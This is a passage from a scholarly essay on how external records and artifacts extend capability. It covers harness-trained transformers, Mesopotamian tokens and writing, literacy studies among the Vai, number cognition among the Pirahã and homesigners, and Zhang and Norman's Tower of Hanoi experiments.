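$$|\Sigma|^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c \log_2 |\Sigma|},$$

which is polynomial in $n$. A circuit can check all of them side by side and add only two layers.

In this example, though, the harness does all the searching, and a printed table of roads could replace the model. The result still shows that the whole system can solve a problem far too hard for the part that answers the questions. The limit applies only to short chains, since Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about $n^2$ written steps are enough for route-finding problems.

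#### Brackets and box-pushing puzzles

Gai and colleagues then trained small transformers, with about 680,000 weights each, on two tasks. The first was to write rows of 64 correctly matched brackets of four kinds. After each step, a harness estimated the chance of still finishing correctly and could undo the step. The second was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, here on a 5-by-5 grid. Some Sokoban tests used the same backtracking harness. Others used A* search, which keeps a list of positions and always continues from the one with the lowest score, calculated as the number of moves made so far plus an estimate of the distance left. The model picked the two most likely moves from each position.

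With A* search, the teacher solved 99 percent of ordinary puzzles and 98 percent of a set that had more puzzles with long solutions. Students that learned only from the teacher's records did worse than the original model without a harness, while students that started from the original model and trained further stayed at about its level. In the backtracking version of Sokoban, even twenty times as many records made almost no difference.

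Larger students did better. On Sokoban with backtracking, the largest outperformed the teacher. With A* search, all students trailed the teacher, by 65 percentage points for the smallest and 13 for the best.

A simpler harness was also easier to learn from. One version deleted the last four brackets whenever a perfect checker found a mistake. A student of the same size scored 97.0 percent on rows like those in its training data, compared with the teacher's 99.6. But when the four kinds of bracket appeared with different frequencies, the student scored 67.7 percent, hardly better than the original model's 65.0, while the teacher scored 87.3.

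To test longer chains of thought, Gai and colleagues trained models to write out different numbers of steps, starting from the first, before answering arithmetic problems with 20 operations. The harness drew 16 suggestions for each step from the model and compared them with the correct solution, which gave it an unfair advantage. With the harness, accuracy was high however many steps the model had learned to write. Without it, accuracy rose with the number of steps, jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and then matched the accuracy with the harness. The model's own writing could replace the harness, but only when the model wrote out nearly the whole solution.

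The theorem doesn't fully explain the gaps on the brackets and Sokoban tasks. It applies to students with very short chains of thought, but these students wrote out the entire search, which some transformer could do in principle. The gaps are more likely due to the students' small size or the difficulty of learning the procedure, and the success of larger students fits either explanation.

#### Competition mathematics

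Gai and colleagues ran a more realistic test with Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, on competition mathematics. The largest harness called the model 85 times for each problem. In each of the first 64 calls, the model tried the problem from scratch. It then combined the solutions in groups of four, using 16 calls to reduce the 64 solutions to 16, 4 calls to reduce those to 4, and a last call to combine those into one.

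The harness raised accuracy from about 31 percent to 43.6 percent. After training on the harness's records, the same model working alone levelled off at about 36 percent, so training recovered about two fifths of the gain. Adjusting more of its weights added 2.2 percentage points. A larger student, with 4 billion weights, overtook the teacher, but it may have been better at mathematics to begin with, so this comparison doesn't isolate the capacity to absorb a harness.

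More calls don't always help. The same kind of harness gave no clear gain at five to seven calls with QED-Nano, a model trained specifically to write proofs. It gave a clear gain at 40 calls, but the full record of those calls was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the length of the model's context window and too long for any student model to train on in one piece.

### Exact steps and real mistakes

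Turing's human computer never slips, and the proofs about transformers likewise assume that every step goes exactly right. How much real models gain from notes and written skills is a question for experiments, and one reason is that small error rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

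For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000. To finish 1,000 steps with 99 percent reliability, a model could make only about one mistake in 100,000 steps. A mechanism that can't get through the first few pages without an error therefore gains little from unlimited paper.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three models about 200,000 prompts involving long, repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding numbers, and found that the formula for independent errors fitted the results poorly. Their own formula usually fitted well. It predicts that accuracy stays near 100 percent for short tasks and then declines, but for long tasks the decline is much slower than the independent-error formula predicts. The 37 percent figure therefore illustrates the problem and is not a forecast for any particular model.

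Records also make it possible to catch mistakes. Suppose a harness runs every step three times and keeps the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the failure rate per step falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37 percent to 99.7 percent, for three times the work. But voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake all three times. To catch a repeated mistake, the check has to differ from the original step, as when a bookkeeper adds a column from top to bottom and then from bottom to top.

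## The historical record: from clay tokens to writing and place-value numerals

Bookkeepers in ancient Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, left the longest known series of devices for counting and keeping records. They worked in clay, which survives where wood and string rot, so archaeologists can put the devices in chronological order and often tell what people used them for. It is much harder to tell whether the devices made people more capable.

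### From tokens to tablets

In *Tokens and Writing*, the archaeologist Schmandt-Besserat begins with the small clay cones, spheres and disks that farming villagers made from about 7500 BC (an uncalibrated radiocarbon date, several centuries too recent). On her account, each token stood for one unit of one product, such as a cone for a small measure of grain or an egg-shaped token for a jar of oil. Three jars took three tokens, as in a tally. An official could plan the supplies for a festival by arranging tokens in rows and columns, without having to move the sacks and animals themselves.

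Loose tokens are easy to lose, and anyone can add one. By about 3500 BC, accountants were enclosing them in hollow clay balls, which archaeologists call envelopes. Once an official had rolled an engraved seal over the wet clay, nobody could change the contents without breaking the ball. The ball also hid the tokens, so some accountants pressed them into the outside before putting them in. About 150 envelopes survive, according to *Numerical Literacy in Mesopotamia* (2013), a report in Archaeology magazine. Christopher Woods of the University of Chicago CT-scanned 20 of them and found 14 kinds of token inside.

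Once the marks were on the outside, the tokens inside were unnecessary. Schmandt-Besserat estimates that within about a century, accountants were pressing the same marks into solid clay tablets. A tablet took less work, and anyone trained could read it at a glance, though the reader still had to know what the numbers counted. Some tablets add one or two signs for the goods, such as herd animals or dairy products (Matthews, Richardson and colleagues, 2025, *Information Revolutions and Information Transitions*).

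Around 3200 BC, scribes in the city of Uruk began to use hundreds of such signs, in a system scholars call proto-cuneiform. On one tablet, they could now record the goods, the amounts, and the people and institutions involved. Recording 33 jars of oil had required 33 tokens, but now took only seven marks: three round marks for the tens, three wedges for the ones and one sign for a jar of oil. *The Earliest Mesopotamian Writing* describes a tablet about the transfer of 14 people, possibly slaves, with names in columns on one side and the total on the other. An official who had never seen these people could check the total against the names.

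### How much of the token theory survives

Schmandt-Besserat also argues that tokens formed a single system for thousands of years, and that many of the signs on the tablets began as pictures of tokens. Zimansky (1993) tested this by entering Schmandt-Besserat's catalogue of about 7,400 tokens into a database. She had sorted them into 508 subtypes, 58 percent of which appeared once or not at all. The token she reads as "sheep" is a disk with a cross on it, which closely resembles the written sign for sheep. Later scribes in the region recorded sheep constantly, but the catalogue contains only 15 of these tokens, compared with 60 of the token she reads as "nails". Zimansky thinks it more likely that people in different times and places used the few shapes that are easy to make in clay for whatever they wanted.

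Bennison-Chapman (2018) came to a similar view in *Reconsidering ‘Tokens’* after studying almost 3,000 of the earliest clay objects and collecting information from 56 more sites. People probably counted with some of these objects, but the objects also had other uses, and there is no evidence that early farming villages shared a system of symbols.

These criticisms leave the later steps mostly intact. Tokens sealed inside a marked envelope surely recorded something, and Dahl (2025), in *The early development of the cuneiform writing system, and its regional adaptation*, still traces the invention of writing through tokens, envelopes and numerical tablets. The number signs probably come from these devices, but the word signs may have several origins. Some resemble designs that officials had long carved on their seals, such as a fringed cloth and a jar in a net. Piotr Michalowski, quoted on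 the website of the Urkesh excavations, goes further and argues that proto-cuneiform was a new kind of system that arose in a burst of social change, even though its inventors borrowed from older ones.

The older devices also stayed in use. Excavators at Tapeh Tyalineh in western Iran found 7,048 seal impressions and several tokens from about 5,000 years ago, when scribes at Uruk had already been writing for some time (*New discovery prompts reconsideration of prehistoric administration and bureaucracy*, a 2026 news item from the archaeology journal *Antiquity*). At Ziyaret Tepe in Turkey, others have found many tokens from the first millennium BC, two thousand years after the first tablets. Matthews and colleagues, who catalogued almost 45,000 objects from 99 Iranian sites, found that Iranian societies took up seals and writing more hesitantly than Mesopotamian ones, perhaps because their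 farming was more precarious. Some peoples in the north and west used none of these devices, although they had literate neighbours.

Schmandt-Besserat also believes that people using tokens had no numbers separate from the things they counted, and that writing separated "three" from "three jars of oil" within about a century. The tablets from Uruk suggest a slower change. *The Earliest Mesopotamian Writing* lists at least five counting systems, and which one a scribe used depended on the goods. A round mark was worth ten wedges when scribes counted slaves, but only six when they measured barley. It took until about 2000 BC for scribes to develop a place-value system, in which the same wedge could mean 1, 60 or 3,600 depending on its position. *The Origins of Writing and Arithmetic* warns that even when people keep using a symbol for the same thing, the thinking behind it can change substantially.

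### The case that writing made logic possible

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that people without writing adjust their account of the past to fit the present, usually without noticing. One of their examples is Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, its people said the founder had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of the state's seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people said the founder had five sons. We know about the change only because British officials had written down the earlier version.

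A reader with two written versions of the same account can see that they disagree and ask which is true. Goody and Watt thought this happened on a large scale in ancient Greece, where the alphabet was simple enough for many people to learn. They thought such comparisons encouraged the Greeks to separate history from myth and to study logic.

In *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), Goody turned to lists and tables. Whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable rarely matters in conversation, but it matters to someone dividing foods into two columns. Someone who draws up a table also notices its empty cells and may wonder what belongs there. Writing changes arguments in a similar way, because a reader can go back over each step and compare it with the others, while a listener has to rely on memory. Walter Ong took the idea furthest in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), arguing that writing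 restructures consciousness, so that literate people think differently even when they are only talking.

### The long delay, and other possible causes

If writing has these effects, most took a long time to appear. About 90 percent of the early tablets from Uruk and nearby sites are administrative records, and most of the rest are word lists that scribes copied in training. In *The Origins of Writing as a Problem of Historical Epistemology*, Damerow (2006) argues that proto-cuneiform was not written speech. For example, scribes combined the signs for a head and a bowl to record that an office had issued rations, and the combination came to mean "eat" only later. The first letters date from nearly a thousand years after the first tablets, although a Sumerian story has a king invent writing because his messenger can't remember a long message. Aristotle worked out his logic almost two thousand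 years after those letters.

The word lists are a problem for Goody's claim that writing a list encourages people to question its categories. One of them gives about 140 official titles and occupations in order of rank, and scribes copied it with little change for nearly a thousand years, including titles that had long been obsolete. Perhaps people need lists before they can criticise categories systematically, but lists alone didn't make the scribes do it. Goody and Watt could reply that few people could read cuneiform. That is fair, but it makes the spread of literacy the important cause, and that spread depends on schools, politics and trade as well as on the script.

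Brian Street made a general objection of this kind in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984). He argued that Goody treated literacy as "autonomous", with the same effects everywhere, when its effects depend on who teaches it and what people use it for. The historian Geoffrey Lloyd, for instance, traced Greek interest in proof partly to the habit of arguing in law courts and political assemblies, which Mesopotamian scribes didn't share. Ancient India provides another possible counterexample. Pāṇini described Sanskrit in almost 4,000 tightly connected rules, and scholars disagree about whether he used writing, but his successors passed the rules on by memory. Goody later conceded that he and Watt should perhaps have written of the "implications" of literacy instead of its consequences.

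Historians can't easily separate the effects of writing from those of the changes around it. Writing appeared at Uruk along with a large city, a temple economy that collected and redistributed goods, full-time specialists and a growing population. Any of these might have increased what people could do, and some may have caused writing to develop. In *Tokens in China, Europe and Africa* (2012), Schmandt-Besserat notes that people in many parts of the world made similar clay counters, but credits Uruk's state administration with turning them into writing.

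More independent cases would help, but few exist. Damerow points out that early writing appears in Iran soon after Mesopotamia, then in the Indus valley, Crete and China, a pattern typical of a technology that spreads. In *Numerical Notation*, Chrisomalis counts about 100 systems of written numerals in the past five thousand years, but perhaps only seven independent inventions, which he considers too few for statistical analysis. Researchers who want to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling have had to study living people, such as the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a script outside school.

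### Donald's exograms and Overmann's material forms

In *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991), the psychologist Merlin Donald made a claim that depends less on writing in particular. He described three transitions in human thinking. The first two involved changes in the brain and produced skilled imitation, then language. The third was a change in technology, which he called external symbolic storage. Donald contrasted memory traces in the brain with "exograms", his word for records outside it. Exograms can outlast their makers, be moved, grow to any length and be rearranged. People could therefore build on thoughts that no single person could have held in mind.

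Donald's account is easier to reconcile with the long delay, since it includes pictures and tallies as well as writing, and allows for records that accumulated gradually. But it is harder to test, because almost any growth in knowledge since the Ice Age would fit it. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew complained that Donald moved too quickly from cave paintings to writing and neglected the symbolic objects early farmers made in between.

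In *The Material Origin of Numbers* (2019), Karenleigh Overmann argues that people's idea of number depends partly on the things they count with. Counting on fingers encourages grouping by fives and tens. Notches on a stick can continue past ten but are fixed in place, whereas people can move and regroup tokens. Written numerals are compact enough to set out in tables, where people can look for relations between them.

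*On Tools Making Minds* (Overmann and Wynn, 2019) applies the same approach to writing. Around 3200 BC, the sign for "head" was a recognisable picture of one. About 800 years later, it was an arrangement of wedges that nobody could read without training. Overmann and Wynn suggest that handwriting trained the brains of each generation of scribes to recognise signs by their features, so the signs no longer had to look like what they represented.

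Brain scans of living readers support part of this, but the shapes of the signs are weak evidence about ancient brains. Pressing straight wedges into clay is also faster than drawing curves, which could explain much of the change. In *Beyond Writing*, Overmann adds that literacy seems to develop only where there is enough demand for reading and writing, as in a state bureaucracy, so the state is part of her explanation too.

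### An empire that kept its accounts on string

The Inka ruled perhaps ten million people along the Andes for about a century before the Spanish conquest began in 1532. They collected taxes as labour, filled storehouses and took censuses without writing in the usual sense. Their officials used khipu, knotted cords hanging from a main cord.

In 1912, Leland Locke showed that many khipu record numbers in base ten, with the value of a knot depending on its height on the cord. To record 352, an official tied three knots in the hundreds position, five in the tens position, and a long knot with two turns at the bottom. An empty space served as zero. Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine (2005) found that numbers on some khipu from Puruchuco, near Lima, add up to numbers on others from the same group. Officials had apparently summed local accounts and passed the totals up through three levels of administration.

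So a large state can run its accounts without written words. This counts against any claim that bureaucracy requires writing, but it supports Donald's broader claim, since the Inka had a sophisticated external record with place value. The khipu may also have recorded more than numbers, though scholars have long disputed this. They don't settle whether formal logic needs writing, because nearly everything known about Inka thought comes from accounts written after the conquest, and the absence of an Inka logician from those accounts proves very little.

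### Three centuries of two kinds of numerals

Hindu-Arabic numerals, the digits 0 to 9, originated in India and reached Europe through Arabic sources. Their adoption there is a more direct test of what a better notation does than the arrival of writing. Europeans already had writing and numerals, so the change was much narrower. If the digits' advantages were enough to drive adoption, Europeans should have switched quickly.

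Europeans were slow to adopt Hindu-Arabic numerals. Monks in Spain copied the digits 1 to 9 into a manuscript in 976, and Fibonacci explained the full system to Latin readers in 1202. In 1299, the money-changers' guild in Florence forbade its members to use the new numerals in their account books. According to the historian Dirk Struik, the Medici used both Roman and Hindu-Arabic numerals in their accounts during much of the fifteenth century and did not switch completely until 1494. Many English accountants still used Roman numerals well after 1500.

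One reason for the delay is that few people calculated with Roman numerals. People usually moved counters on a board and wrote down the result, much as Inka officials seem to have worked out sums with stones or seeds before tying the knots. Written arithmetic therefore had to compete with the counting board, which was fast and needed no paper. Some people also worried about fraud, since a forger can easily turn a 0 into a 6 or a 9.

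The reasons for the eventual switch are less clear. Cheaper paper made written arithmetic more practical, and Italian schools taught it to merchants' sons. But Chrisomalis observes that most written numerals, even today, are used for things like page numbers, dates and prices rather than mathematics, and ease of calculation is no advantage for those purposes. In a later book, *Reckonings* (2020), he puts more weight on printing, the growth of literacy, and the fact that a notation becomes more useful as more people can read it. Paper, schools and printing all spread through Europe between about 1300 and 1500, so it is very hard to tell how much each contributed.

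## Comparisons between peoples: literacy without schools and life without number words

Psychologists can study the effects of literacy by comparing people today who read with people who don't. They have to separate these effects from those of schooling, because almost everywhere, people who read have also spent years at school answering questions about things outside their own lives.

### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

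In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, where the government was moving peasants onto collective farms and running literacy campaigns. Luria and his colleague Lev Vygotsky, who was too ill to travel, expected to find that people's thinking depended on their way of life.

In one task, Luria showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and asked which three belonged together. A person sorting by category leaves out the log, because it isn't a tool. Most of the illiterate peasants wanted to keep it, since the tools are no use without wood. In another task, Luria told people that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that only someone who had been there could say. Young people with only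 a year or two of schooling usually sorted by category and concluded that the bears were white.

The man was declining to vouch for something he had heard from a stranger, which isn't illogical. Many of the peasants could draw conclusions when the premises concerned things they knew. The task measured, at least in part, whether people would treat a question as a puzzle.

Luria also couldn't tell which change in people's lives had caused the difference. Those who could read usually had some schooling, and many worked on collective farms, where they helped plan the work. Alber and Kölbl (2025), in *Literacy and illiteracy, its relational other*, point out that Luria never tried to separate schooling from literacy. They also criticise him for accepting collectivisation without question and for assuming that people and societies develop in a line from illiterate to literate.

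In the 1970s, Michael Cole, Donald Sharp and Charles Lave studied schooling in Mexico's Yucatán, where people of the same age had very different amounts of it. *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's own laboratory, LCHC, summarises the results. Schooled and unschooled people did equally well when a problem depended on how familiar things work together. Schooled people did better when they had to sort by category, and unschooled people more often treated hypothetical questions as questions of fact, as Luria's peasants had. But the researchers doubted that school had made anyone a better thinker in general, observing that nobody expects a master carpenter to be a skilled electrician or ballet dancer, although all three need good coordination.

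### The Vai and their three scripts

To study reading without schooling, Cole and the psychologist Sylvia Scribner went to the Vai, a farming people in north-western Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, with about 200 characters that each stand for a syllable. Scribner and Cole estimated in *Literacy without Schooling* (1978) that 20 to 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it. A friend or relative usually taught them in their spare time over two weeks to two months, and the lessons typically ended when the learner could write a letter without mistakes. In practice, women didn't learn it.

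Some Vai learned other scripts. In Qur'anic schools, boys met around a fire twice a day to recite verses in Arabic, though most never understood the language. A smaller group learned English in government and mission schools, mostly outside Vai country. *Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports that people used English for national politics and business, Arabic for religion, and Vai for letters, accounts and lists, such as who had given what at a funeral. About a fifth of the literate men could write both Vai and Arabic.

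Scribner and Cole began with questionnaires and tests for more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those on which other psychologists had based their claims about literacy. People with more years of schooling did better, especially when they had to explain their answers. Readers of the Vai script did no better than non-readers on any of the tests. *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), which summarises the researchers' 1981 book, reports that living in a town was the only factor consistently associated with sorting by category. Luria's sorting results may therefore partly reflect changes in people's lives other than reading or school.

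Goody and others had suggested that writing makes people more aware of how language works, so Scribner and Cole next asked people to define words, solve syllogisms, distinguish a thing from its name and explain what was wrong with ungrammatical sentences. Vai readers had a consistent advantage only in explaining the grammatical mistakes, probably because they often discussed whether a phrase in a letter was proper Vai. Scores on the different tasks hardly correlated, so there was no sign of a single awareness of language that literacy could have raised.

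### Tests built around what readers do

After a year with few positive results, Scribner and Cole began watching what people did with each script and designing tests that called for similar skills.

Vai letter writers often begin by saying what kind of message will follow, which helps when they aren't there to explain it. The researchers taught people a simple board game in which two players race counters across coloured stripes. They then asked them to explain the game, without the board, to someone who had never seen it, and to dictate a letter about it for someone far away. High school students gave the most information, followed by Vai readers, then Arabic readers, then non-readers. Vai readers also usually said what sort of game it was before giving the rules.

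The Vai script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, which can change a word's meaning, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. To test whether this skill carried over to listening, Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences spoken one syllable every two seconds. Vai readers understood and repeated these better than Arabic readers and non-readers, and advanced Vai readers did best. When the pauses came between whole words, Vai readers had no advantage over other readers.

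Vai readers were also good at picture puzzles in which two words combine to make a third. For example, pictures of a chicken (*ti-ye*) and a paddle (*laa*) together give the word for "waterside". Non-readers solved about half of these puzzles.

Arabic readers had a different advantage, which matched their training in recitation. In one memory test, people heard a list that grew one word at a time, up to 16 words, and repeated it in order after each addition. English students did best, but Arabic readers did better than both Vai readers and non-readers. Arabic readers had no advantage when people could recall words in any order or when they had to retell a story.

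Vai readers did better than Arabic readers at explaining the game but worse at recalling the growing list. That is hard to explain by supposing alone that clever people were more likely to learn to read, because the same readers should then have done better on everything. But nobody assigned the scripts at random, and a trader who writes many letters may also get more practice at explaining things in person. On every task, some non-readers did as well as the readers.

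Scribner and Cole concluded that each kind of literacy brings specific skills, which come from what people repeatedly do with a script. They found no general change in abstraction, reasoning or memory.

### Whether the Vai are a fair test

The psychologist David Olson thought that literacy makes a special kind of logic possible, and he had connected that logic with essays and years of schooling. Vai readers wrote almost nothing like an essay. They rarely read to learn something new, and 78 percent of those interviewed had never exchanged letters with a stranger. Scribner and Cole accepted this limit on their study. They expected people who practised written argument to develop related skills, but they didn't know how to find such people who hadn't also been to school.

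Goody, who worked with them on the records of a Vai religious association, replied that his claims were mainly about what a society does with writing over generations. Someone who learns to read gains access to whatever others have written, and a test of individuals in a place with few books can't measure the effect of a library. This is a fair reply, but it makes his claims much harder to test, because researchers have to compare whole societies that differ in many other ways.

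Other scholars used the Vai results to argue against general claims about literacy. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes a turn in the 1980s towards studying how particular communities use reading and writing. Alber and Kölbl, who belong to this tradition, reject the idea that literacy by itself produces a certain kind of mind or society, though they don't deny that it has effects. They also point out that who counts as literate depends on who is judging. In Benin, people generally regard someone who reads only Arabic as illiterate, however many years they spent at a Qur'anic school.

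The Vai tests also measured only part of what a script can do for its users. People answered aloud, listened or arranged pictures, and nobody could consult a ledger or make notes. In Norman's terms, the tests took the personal viewpoint, so we can infer little from them about how well people perform with a written page. A Vai trader with written accounts can keep track of more debts than one without them, even if both would score the same on a memory test. The lack of a general change in reasoning therefore fits the idea that writing increases what people can do without improving how they think when they don't have the page. It counts against Ong's stronger claim that literate people think differently even when they are only talking.

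### Matching without counting

Number words allow a narrower comparison, because a language can lack them while its speakers reason and talk about other things. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon tested six men and one woman from the Pirahã, a group of a few hundred hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. Most of the data came from four of the men. He described the Pirahã number words as "one", "two" and "many", although the word for "one" could also mean a small amount.

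Gordon laid out objects and asked people to put down the same number of batteries. When both sets were in simple lines, people were right about three quarters of the time, even with the largest sets. They did much worse on most of the harder versions, such as one where they saw the objects for only a second. In another task, he put nuts in a can, took them out one at a time and asked whether any were left. People made mistakes even with very small numbers.

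The mistakes had a pattern. On average, people's answers were close to the right number, but they varied more as the number grew. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was about 15 percent of the number shown:

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the answers}}{\text{number shown}} \approx 0.15.$$

That is 0.6 for four objects and 1.5 for ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, people would be exactly right about 60 percent of the time with four objects but only about 26 percent with ten. American college students show about the same spread when they estimate without counting. The Pirahã were therefore trying to answer correctly, and they were estimating about as well as anyone else does. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities of even four or five, and called this a rare case of language determining what people can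 think.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) returned to the Pirahã and tested 14 people, most of the adults in one village, for *Number as a cognitive technology*. In a naming task, they showed speakers different numbers of spools of thread and asked how many there were. When they added spools one at a time, everyone used *hói*, the word Gordon had translated as "one", for a single spool. But when they started with ten and took spools away, some people used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", in which case Pirahã has no word for exactly one.

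Just before the naming task, the participants had done a series of matching tasks, in which they had to put out as many balloons as there were spools:

| Task | How the researchers presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | In an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 |
| Uneven | In a line, in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| Orthogonal | In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
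| Hidden | In a line that they then covered | 24 of 56 |
| Nuts in a can | One by one, dropped into a cup | 12 of 36 |

Only one of the 14 participants made any mistakes on the one-to-one task. Someone who thought only in approximate quantities would often have been wrong, so people without number words can understand that two sets must match exactly. They had trouble when they had to keep track of the number across time or space. In the orthogonal task, for example, the spools stayed in view, but people could no longer put each balloon next to its spool. Frank and colleagues suggest that Gordon's participants may have done worse on the simplest task because his batteries rolled around on an uneven surface.

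In 2012, Caleb Everett and Keren Madora retested the Pirahã and again found errors on one-to-one matching with more than three objects. They suggested a different explanation, that people in the village Frank and colleagues had visited were more practised because Madora had introduced number words there. So few people and villages have been tested that it is hard to say whether untrained speakers can reliably do the simplest task. In all three studies, the Pirahã had trouble with tasks that needed memory.

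Evidence also comes from the Mundurukú, who have no words for numbers above five. Pica and colleagues report in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) that the Mundurukú could compare and add large quantities approximately but failed at exact arithmetic above four or five. But both they and the Pirahã had little everyday use for large exact numbers. The Pirahã, for instance, traded without money. Having little need for such numbers might explain why both peoples lacked the words and the skill.

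### Nicaraguan adults who invented their own gestures

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, in *Number without a language model* (2011), studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who lacked number words but lived among people who counted. The four couldn't hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language. They communicated with hearing people through gestures of their own, called homesign. All four had paid jobs, and they could usually tell, for example, whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note.

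When they retold a story, they held up fingers to show how many things there were, but the number was not always right. One of them held up nine fingers for ten sheep. When asked, with no time limit, how many items were on a card, they were always right for up to three items but right only 44 percent of the time for more than three. In matching tasks with more than three objects, they were right 33 percent of the time. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91 percent, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 percent, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling can explain the gap.

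The homesigners understood that numbers are exact. The experimenter put objects in a box, showed the number with her fingers, and then either changed the number or did something that left it the same, such as stirring the objects. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97 percent of the time when the number was the same and never when it had changed. But they lacked a dependable way of working out the new number.

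Homesigners lack any conventional language, so missing number words may not be the only cause of their difficulty. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* links learning a first language late to difficulties even with one to three objects, which people are thought to handle without counting. Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas partly addressed this problem in 2011 by testing deaf Nicaraguan adults who varied in how well they could count. They concluded that living among people who count isn't enough, and that people need a memorised sequence of number symbols. They also found that people can acquire the ability as adults.

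Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, people who share a language differ in how far they can count. MIT News describes a study that compared 15 people whose counting stopped between six and 20 with 15 others who could reach 40 or more. Both groups did fairly well at simple matching. On harder tasks, the first group seemed to start estimating once the number passed the highest they could count to. This is better evidence than a comparison between two peoples, although those who count higher may also have had more schooling or more practice with numbers.

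Being from the Amazon does not prevent people from matching quantities exactly. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words. The speakers matched up to 20 blocks with 95 to 97 percent accuracy, and they got 88 percent right when they had to remember a series of knocks in random order. They did about as well as 12 speakers of Portuguese, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The study did not test quantities above 20, where Awetý's number words run out.

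### Whether a count list is an external artifact

People made number words, pass them on, and use them to think. Frank and colleagues call them a "cognitive technology" and compare them with alphabetic writing. Hawks, in *Understanding numbers as cognitive technology*, accepts that some technology may exist only in the mind. A count list could qualify as a cognitive artifact on a broad definition like Hutchins's, but it isn't an external representation. A spoken word is gone as soon as someone says it, and a person can count silently with nothing outside the head.

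Memorising a count list changes a person's brain, though not their genes. The number studies are therefore good evidence that people with similar inherited brains can differ a great deal in what they can do, but weaker evidence for what an unchanged brain or model gains from external records. In a language model, the closest counterpart to a memorised count list would be something learned in training and stored in the weights.

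Counting in practice often falls between the two. Awetý speakers count on their fingers and toes, and their number words describe the process. The word for ten means roughly "our hands are complete", and the word for six refers to the count crossing to the other hand. Counters can see and feel the running total on their fingers, and the words give them a name for each total that they can remember or tell someone else.

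An external record can also help people match quantities without number words. In the one-to-one task, the line of spools is the record, and a person only has to put one balloon beside each spool. Someone who put a pebble aside whenever a spool dropped into the cup could solve the hardest of the five tasks in the same way. Frank and colleagues point out that the Pirahã had no practice with such methods. The homesigners used their fingers as a tally for objects they could see, but none did so for objects they felt one at a time, when a tally would have helped most.

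## Controlled comparisons: the same people with a different artifact

The Pirahã and the homesigners differ from their comparison groups in many ways besides number words. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving the same people two versions of an artifact, or by randomly assigning each person to one version.

### Oranges, doughnuts and coffee

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks of different sizes between three poles, following rules about which disk can go where. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, used a version with three objects and three rules:

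1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object in a place.

Eighteen students heard a story about a waitress in an eccentric restaurant who has to get three orders to the right customers while following a set of rules. Each student solved the puzzle three times, using different objects each time, in an order that varied from student to student. The shortest solution took seven moves with each set of objects.

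In one version, the objects were oranges on plates. Oranges don't stop a player from breaking the rules, so students had to remember all three. In another, the objects were doughnuts (plastic rings) on poles. As long as a player follows rule 2, the largest ring on each pole is on top, and only the top ring can come off, so the poles enforce rule 3. The last version used full cups of coffee, which students could stack. They couldn't take a cup from under another one, and putting a small cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee. The cups therefore enforced rules 2 and 3, so Zhang and Norman told students only about rule 1.

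The three versions allow exactly the same moves. Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment:

| Version | Rules to remember | Time (seconds) | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Doughnuts | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

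Students solved the coffee version in less than half the time they needed for the oranges. The difference between doughnuts and coffee was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 18 people. All the errors concerned rules that students had to remember, but this is partly a result of the design, since rules that the cups enforce are hard to break. The times and the numbers of moves are therefore better evidence than the errors.

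Zhang and Norman suggest two reasons for the gain. Players can check an enforced rule by looking, which leaves more of their memory free for planning. The cups may also have made it easier to notice that getting the smallest object into its final place first is a good strategy. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with coffee, compared with 11 with oranges and 10 with doughnuts. But they made fewer errors with doughnuts than with oranges even though they used the strategy no more often, so that probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

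After the games, few students could state the rules that the cups had enforced, even though they had followed them. This fits Norman's personal viewpoint, in which the artifact gives the person a different task. The coffee version also relied on the students' existing knowledge. A player could physically have put the small cup on the large one, but didn't because they knew a waitress shouldn't spill coffee.

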